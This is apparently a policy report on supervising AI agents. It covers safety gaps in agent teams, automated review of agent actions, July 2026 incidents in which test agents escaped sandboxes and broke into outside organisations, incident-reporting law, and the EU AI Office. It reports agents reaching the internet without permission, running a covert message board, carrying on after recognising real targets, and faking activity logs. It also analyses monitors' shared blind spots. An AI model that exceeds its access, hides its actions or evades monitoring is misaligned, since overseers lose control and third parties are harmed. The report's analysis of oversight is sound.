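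When several agents share a job, each may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible with the patients in the test, so the researchers could see which goal the agents put first.

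Software built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. Agents in a team tended to stay within their assigned parts. They tested the complete system less often, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. A statistical analysis attributed 84% of the gap to these three behaviours. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, and the three behaviours explained the results less well. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

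Naming one AI agent on a programming team as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to about 32 points and worked more reliably across models. Telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety did not close the gap. Because the lead was an AI agent and all the models were Anthropic's, the result does not show that a human safety officer would have the same effect. Still, naming a lead is a simple measure for deployers to try, and the result is a reason for caution about plans that spread oversight across departments without giving anyone final responsibility.

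### How far AI can review AI

The main reply to these difficulties is that AI can do the checking. If software examines every action and passes on only the suspicious ones, a few people can cover far more work than they could read. Claude Code now works roughly this way. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check, instead of manual approval, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The check examines each action, and if it blocks one, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

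In the experiment with planted commands, the automated check blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that software can spot plainly dangerous commands better than a tired person can. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

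Many failures contain no dangerous command. A check that examines one action at a time could approve every step of the fly analysis and many of the vending machine's sales.

Reviewers may also share blind spots, which limits how much a second reviewer adds. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of this. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. Together, the testers and the software would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. Two AI reviewers built on the same model might share even more blind spots. Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the safety gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Shared blind spots could explain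 this, but so could reviewers focusing too narrowly on the part of the work they were checking.

False alarms use up the time that automation saves. The hypothetical company in the first section had 100,000 agent actions a day and 100 hours for review. Suppose ten of those actions are harmful, and an AI reviewer catches 89% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. People would receive about nine real problems and 1,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at three minutes each would take about 50 hours, half the time available. Software would have examined every action, whereas people alone could examine only 2%. But at the growth rates assumed for that company, checking the alarms would take more time than the reviewers have in the second year. By the third, the false-alarm rate would have to be below half a percent for them to keep up.

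Anthropic's design avoids part of this work by letting the agent try another route before it involves a person. This works when a safe alternative exists, but less well when the user needs to delete a database. AI reviewers that write comments create a different kind of work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 89% checked whether the AI's comments were valid. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume.

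If software does most of the checking, an organisation also needs some way to find out whether its staff still understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies, in which staff explain a piece of work to independent examiners without AI's help, much as a student defends a thesis. If nobody can explain an important part, releases that depend on it stop until someone can. With a share f of the work failing this standard, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

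1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. No company has yet published results from such audits. The examiners would need to be about as expert as the people they question, so they would come from the same small group of specialists, whose time is already short.

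## The July 2026 agent break-ins and the reporting of incidents

When supervision inside a company fails, outsiders can learn from the failure only if someone reports it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. Both companies had been measuring how well their models could hack, using versions without the safeguards that customers' versions have, but neither had asked a model to attack a real organisation.

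### Who noticed, and when

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs came in late May, when a team at the company noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The next warning came on July 4, when heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled it did not grasp what the May discovery meant. The security team opened an incident on July 5 and made repairs, and the tests resumed. By July 11, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

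Hugging Face detected the intrusion the following week and published a notice on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model carried out the attack. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. The next day, its investigators connected the alert to Hugging Face's notice, and by July 21 OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public. Hugging Face had therefore found the break-in before OpenAI, whose models carried it out, and the public learned of OpenAI's role about eight weeks after the first internal sighting.

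OpenAI has software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after improving the software with what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on July 23 and that the company stopped all its hacking tests that day. By July 24 it had found the three incidents, which involved six runs. On July 27 it notified Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment the models had been using, and contacted the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incidents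 dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained about the Hugging Face case in TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*: "We learned of it from a corporate blog." But according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a European Commission official told reporters on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public. Both accounts may be true, since the Commission could have received private notice without telling Parliament. Any notice of OpenAI's role can have come little more than a day before the public learned of it, since OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and published on July 21.

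### How incident reporting is meant to work

A reporting law defines the kind of event that must be reported (the trigger), sets a deadline, and names a recipient, usually an authority that can ask questions and press for repairs. The authority or the company then investigates the cause, and somebody passes the lessons to others who might suffer the same failure. That last step is easy to neglect. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, and it would not have done so if OpenAI had only notified an official in confidence. Two members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face case with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on the ability to shut models down, but that ability is useful only to someone who knows that something is wrong.

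The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), distinguishes between the European AI Act's two sets of reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The Article 73 duties have little bearing on the July events, which involved general-purpose models under test.

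Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Their reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. The Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious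 incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Under New York's RAISE Act, developers have only 72 hours and must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

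Suppose that all three sets of rules had applied to the July events, and that the clock started when each company linked its own models to a break-in. The reports would have fallen due on these dates:

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | OpenAI (from July 20) | Anthropic (from July 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | AI Office | July 25 | July 29 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | August 4 | August 8 |
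| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | July 23 | July 27 |

OpenAI made its public statement before all of its reporting deadlines. Anthropic made its statement after two of its three deadlines, so only an earlier private notice would have met those two.

### Would a report have been due?

EU law arguably required the companies to report these incidents, but that reading has several weak points. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype. That argument covers only part of the break-in, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page. Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7,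 Mythos 5 and an internal test model, and the company does not say which of them were on the market when the tests ran.

It is also doubtful whether the break-ins caused the kind of harm the Act covers. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which lists death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A computer break-in is not on the list, so the five-day deadline comes mainly from the voluntary Code. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for a late report in July, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

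The starting date of a reporting period matters as much as the deadline. If the period starts only once a company understands its incident, a company that is slower to understand it gets more time to report it. Had OpenAI's period started when it opened the incident on July 5, a report would have been due on July 10, before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

California's definition is narrower. Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, analyse it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

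KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the words about testing as excluding the whole episode. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the text, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This finding makes deception easier to argue, but a materially greater risk of catastrophe is still hard to prove.

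An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services had already told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face case "did not meet the threshold". Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well. Its models had been told that they had no internet access, and for most of each run they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. New York's deadline is shorter, so once its law is in force, the same small set of incidents will be reported sooner. As in California, the public will also be able to report incidents, and developers will have to state in their reports whether an incident involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

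Even if California did receive a report, its officials might not have warned anyone else. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from the state's public records law. It allows officials to share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not list rival companies running similar tests.

### Why agent incidents are hard to report

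An incident report is supposed to identify a cause, but an agent's behaviour usually has several. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded its model for probing the systems around it. The test also included tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents kept trying instead of giving up, and they did so on systems that depended on another company's flawed software.

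The settings also mattered a great deal. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A report that blamed only the model or only the settings would therefore mislead, since the training had also made the behaviour more likely.

Anthropic attributes its incidents mainly to an operational failure. It told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. Yet Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, while the internal test model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Three uncontrolled cases are too few to rank the models, as Anthropic acknowledges, but they make a single cause implausible. Article 73 sensibly allows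 for uncertainty about causes in high-risk systems, since a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm is enough to trigger a report, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The evidence is also scattered among companies. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder but could not tell whose model it was. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, which showed what they were trying to do. OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, whose owners may hold further records. In the Anthropic case, Anthropic had the transcripts, while Irregular ran the environment. The state laws require the developer to report, but the developer may know nothing about the damage, and the victim may not know that an AI agent was involved.

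Repairs can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, it also wiped the agents' message board, though it could still date the first message to May 12. The AI Act forbids providers of high-risk systems to investigate in ways that could compromise a later study of the causes, unless they tell the authorities first. A company responding to an intrusion will often have to change its systems before it understands what happened, so a quick, incomplete first notice is more useful than a polished one that arrives later.

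Near misses are probably the most valuable incidents to report and the least likely to qualify for mandatory reporting. The sighting in late May and the outage of July 4 harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so no American law required a report, yet an outside expert who heard about both might have questioned the decision to resume testing. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting requirements should depend on how much an event would teach the government or the public. They argue against waiting for proof of deception or catastrophic risk, because authorities get such proof from reports.

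A lower threshold would produce many more reports for staff to read. The AI Office unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people in July. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine minor events into periodic reports and send a brief notice first when a full report would interfere with repairs. That would help, but a periodic report covering the May sighting might have arrived after the break-in.

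### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

Companies publicly disclosed these incidents without a clear legal duty to do so. OpenAI published within about a day of making the connection, and Anthropic within a week of starting its search. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed similar cases days later. OpenAI's eventual account was far more detailed than the short description the state laws require, and the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence for voluntary disclosure, because the two victims it reached had noticed nothing and it could probably have kept quiet.

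OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in might have come out even if OpenAI had said nothing, because Hugging Face had already published its notice and called in the police and outside investigators. In a second case that spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with about 17,000 posts. The company did not disclose this until outside researchers published their findings in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI has since filed a report with the Commission, which won't say when the report arrived. Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any harm, so neither the five-day nor the 15-day deadline clearly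 applied.

Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders examine. METR and Redwood Research covered only June 26 to July 13, excluding the sighting in May and the alert on July 19. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, which will not depend on OpenAI's invitation.

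On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. This is real progress, but these cases had stayed private for up to six months, and the framework does not bind any other company. Developers that publish incidents will attract more scrutiny than those that don't, so a purely voluntary system puts them at a disadvantage. A legal duty to report would reduce that disadvantage if it applied to every developer and covered models still being tested.

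The Commission now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Staff could use it to report incidents that their managers have decided to keep quiet, but not incidents that the company itself has missed, as Anthropic had until July.

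## The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is the department of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, that enforces much of the AI Act. The Commission launched the Office in 2024, and its new whistleblower channel sends reports there. Since August 2, 2026, companies that refuse to answer the Office's formal questions have risked a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI, but finds its resources far too small for the job.

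### More than five years from proposal to powers

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act's duties begin in stages. Christoph and the law firm Wilson Sonsini give these dates:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of new general-purpose models |
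| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk systems (postponed) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside regulated products (postponed) |

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A high-risk system either has a use the Act lists, such as hiring, education or the courts, or serves as a safety component in a regulated product.

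The postponement delays the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. Until December 2027, the Act does not require a company whose agent ranks job applicants to assign a competent person to oversee the agent.

Late technical standards were a key reason for the postponement, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The Act states its duties for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but a company needs something more specific before it can test a product and declare that it complies. The Act leaves this detail to a European standards committee whose members come mostly from industry. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and they are due in the last quarter of 2026, so they will have taken about as long to write as the Act took to pass. Under the original timetable, companies would already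 have had to comply by then.

Standards helped slow the Act down, and a *New York Times* investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) found that fears about Europe's competitiveness did too. Even when finished, the standards will leave some questions open. The accuracy standard, for example, offers metrics and methods but does not specify how accurate a system must be to be sold.

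The rules for general-purpose models avoided this bottleneck. Legislators added them late and thought the standards process too slow, so they provided for a Code of Practice instead. Independent experts led the drafting, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand people and organisations. But the Code is voluntary, and it often lets a company choose the measures it considers "appropriate" and justify its choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

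### What the Office can see and stop

A company must notify the Office when it expects a model in training to reach the Act's threshold for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Signatories of the Code also submit a safety framework and, around the time a model goes on sale, a report on its tests and safeguards. Most of this information describes the model before customers use it, so it can soon go out of date.

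If the Office suspects a problem, it can go through five stages, according to Christoph:

1. **Dialogue.** Officials discuss the company's tests and safeguards with it.
2. **Documents.** Under Article 91, the Office can demand technical documents and other information. Its request must state the legal basis and the purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.
3. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses, or to the source code.
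4. **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Office can require the company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
5. **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

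These powers are better suited to a dispute with a company than to an emergency. The procedural rules the Commission adopted in July give companies rights of defence and access to the case file, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). These safeguards are proper but take time, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems within a week of the company's own security team opening an incident. The Office cannot switch off a running agent itself, so it has to require the company to act, and it depends on national authorities if physical coercion is needed.

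A recall is also much less useful for a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot can stop distributing it but cannot retrieve copies already on other people's computers.

### Sharing the work with national authorities

The Office oversees general-purpose models, but it oversees only some of the agents that companies build on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a three-way division, which would apply to agents roughly as follows:

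| Agent | Who oversees the model | Who oversees the agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, which runs on OpenAI's models | AI Office | AI Office |
| An agent built into a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office |
| A software firm's hiring agent, built on Anthropic's model | AI Office | National authority |
| An agent that an EU agency uses | AI Office | European Data Protection Supervisor |

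If a software firm's hiring agent, built on Anthropic's model, starts rejecting qualified people, the national authority can investigate the firm, but the explanation may lie in the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the authority can then ask the AI Office to request information from Anthropic on its behalf. This process seems workable for a few cases a year but slow for many.

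Central enforcement has an advantage for the models themselves. Christoph contrasts it with European data protection law, where 27 national systems have applied the same rules slowly and unevenly. But national authorities still matter for agents, and many were not ready. Member states were still deciding how to structure and staff them when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, and a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts. The Commission warned in August that enforcement would depend on member states giving these authorities enough resources. National governments and the Office are also competing for the same few specialists.

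### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Providers of the most capable models also had to answer questions about systemic risk.

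Christoph had recommended a similar approach in May. He argued that questioning every signatory of the Code would reveal gaps before they became accepted practice, while waiting for a specific failure would make the Office look reactive. Several failures had occurred by August, but the Office still questioned companies that had not reported one.

On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier exaggerated in calling the Act fully enforced, since its duties for high-risk AI systems were still more than a year away.

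In October the Office's inquiries into the summer's break-ins became public. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

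Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the Office has used its power to demand information but has not announced a compulsory model evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine.

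That is not unusually slow for the Commission. Its rules for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023. It opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. AI companies may react the same way, although the platform team had more staff than the AI Office and had years of experience in competition law.

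The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could also fail on a point of law. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research. The Act's structure gives the Commission some support, since companies must notify it about certain models while they are still in training, and signatories of the Code agree to assess risks before deciding whether to develop a model further. But a duty to notify the Office about a model does not oblige a company to test it safely. If the experts are right, much of what happens inside AI companies before release will be outside the Office's control.

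### Staff, pay and equipment

Published staff figures for the Office seem to conflict because they count different groups at different times. The Office has six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. It employed about 125 people in late 2025, against a target of 140. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, by the time Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, answered a parliamentary question in 2026.

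In late July TNW reported that the safety unit had 36 staff. People may have left since the earlier count, or the two counts may have treated temporary staff differently. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, from Politis the same week, gives a combined figure of 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. Those two units enforce the Act, so only about half of the Office's staff do the work that matters most here.

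McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported on July 31 that the Office was expanding by 38 people. Politis reports that about 40 posts should become available in the two units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, in which case the Office received its powers at least five months before it could hire the staff meant to help it use them.

The four recommendations below call for higher numbers. The Code's lead drafters made two of them, and a third comes from a report by the think tank Pour Demain. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, made the other, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

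| Recommended by | Staff concerned | Recommended number | Closest figure for mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code's lead drafters | AI safety unit | 100 | 36 to just over 40 |
| The Code's lead drafters | Everyone implementing the Act | 200 | 71 |
| Voss | The two enforcing units | At least 200 | 71 |
| Pour Demain | Supervision of general-purpose models | At least 160 by 2030 | Between 36 and 71 |

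With 40 more people, the two enforcing units would have about 111, just over half of what Voss wants. All these recommendations come from people who favour strong enforcement, so they may be too high. But the workload gives some reason to take them seriously. With 71 people and more than 30 companies to question, the two units have about two officials per company, and they also have other duties. METR, a private evaluator that mainly studies the risks from agents, employs about 30 people.

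Pay makes it hard to recruit them. Gardhouse and colleagues compared annual base pay for technical roles, mostly senior ones:

| Employer | Base pay (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | 241,000 to 422,000, with some roles above 724,000 |

The company figures come from salary websites, so they are less certain than the official pay scales, and they exclude shares, which can be worth a great deal. EU officials pay very little tax, which narrows the gap with London by an amount the table doesn't show. Even so, the most the Office offers technical staff is less than the British institute's minimum. The Office pays lawyers and policy officers on the same scale, but for them it is competitive with the institute's pay.

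The Office's hiring rules narrow the pool of candidates further. It can employ only EU citizens, while the British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The Office is also informally expected to balance its staff among the 27 member states. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about nineteen months later. But the Office has hired some very good people, including researchers from Google and the British institute.

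The AI Office also needs a lot of computing power to test agents on long tasks, and testing on a small budget can produce misleading results. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research by the British institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when the testers spent more on each evaluation. An office that could run only short tests might therefore conclude that a model was safer than it is. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers, but the Act does not specify where the AI Office should get its computing power. Renting it from a commercial cloud provider might be unsafe when the tests involve a powerful model and sensitive data. The Office could instead test models on the developers' servers, but the developers might then be able to see what it was testing.

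Before August, the Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to several models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which has dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic offered access to Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that contains the Office. Virkkunen pointed out that companies would have to provide access where necessary from August, and the Commission has promised a plan for how this should work.

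The new power should help, but it may not cover every model, because the duties on model providers apply mainly to models on the EU market. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available there, according to Cornelißen.

### A law written for products

More staff would not solve every problem. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the Act's poor fit with agents, which can change after release, to the European product safety law on which legislators modelled it. A toaster manufacturer decides what the toaster is for and checks that it is safe before selling it, and the toaster is still the same when it reaches the buyer.

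The first difficulty is deciding whether an agent is high-risk, which depends largely on its intended use. In a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not clearly classify nearly 40%. An agent that trains a company's employees, for instance, might or might not count as vocational training. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 clarify the rules for general-purpose systems, treating them as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if other materials suggest that those uses are feasible. This should catch the crudest evasions, but customers could still use an agent for hiring even if the provider excludes hiring in all its documents.

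#### Article 14 and the stop button

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

This assumes that a person can follow the agent's actions as they happen and that the agent can be stopped in a safe state, but neither is certain. An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone has read the first few. If someone stops it halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new system, half the staff may go unpaid. Stopping it also cannot recall an email it has already sent.

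Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or describe them to the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to a competent person, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear, but has no clear duty to adopt the measures the provider described. A stricter reading is possible, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which could include those measures. The courts have not had to decide between these readings because the rule does not yet apply.

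Their criticism seems right about fast agents whose actions are hard to undo, but Article 14 could still do some good. Four agents in the AI Agent Index have no documented stop control, and any of them that counted as high-risk would need one. The article requires only oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", so authorities could accept limits set in advance, such as a spending cap, where nobody can watch every step. Whether they will depends on the standards and on how the Commission interprets the article.

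#### The many-hands problem

Agents usually involve several companies. Anthropic supplies the hiring agent's model, the software firm builds the agent, and a bank uses it to screen applicants. The agent may also rely on an outside service to check their qualifications. If that service returns an outdated record, the agent misreads it, and the bank's staff approve the rejection, then each company has contributed to the mistake and none can see all of it. Philosophers and lawyers call this the many-hands problem.

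The Act tries to solve this problem by giving each company duties and requiring those at the start of the chain to inform those further along. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the required information is not detailed enough. The software firm must help the bank detect failures, for instance, but may know little about how the model behaves. The Act binds the outside service even more loosely, treating it as neither a model provider nor a system provider and relying mainly on contracts to make it cooperate.

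The 2026 amendments improved one part of this arrangement. If a company adapts someone else's system for a high-risk use, the original provider must now supply documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system in that way, and cautious legal departments will probably add that statement to every contract.

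Putting the Office in charge of agents whose developer also built the model reduces the number of authorities responsible for products such as Codex and Claude Code. For other agents, Gardhouse and colleagues sensibly suggest that the Office or another central body should pool the information that companies already report under the Act, and that regulators should monitor how agents behave in use instead of relying on occasional reports. The Office could start with the three companies whose models nearly all the leading agents use, but it would need more staff to review the information it received.

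### The Commission's case for a gradual start

The European Commission defends its cautious approach in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. In these dialogues, officials and companies discuss how the companies assess and reduce risks. The dialogues began in 2025, and the Commission says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

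There are good practical reasons for dialogue. The companies know far more about their models than the Office does, and officials may learn more from talking to engineers than from reading documents. Dialogue is also faster than a formal case, which matters to a unit of about 40 people. But it works best when a company has little to hide. The Office failed to get access to Mythos when it could only ask, and it found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the break-ins insufficient. Both cases suggest that dialogue needs to be backed by a credible threat. Outsiders can't tell how often dialogue has worked, because the Commission does not publish a record of what companies changed as a result.

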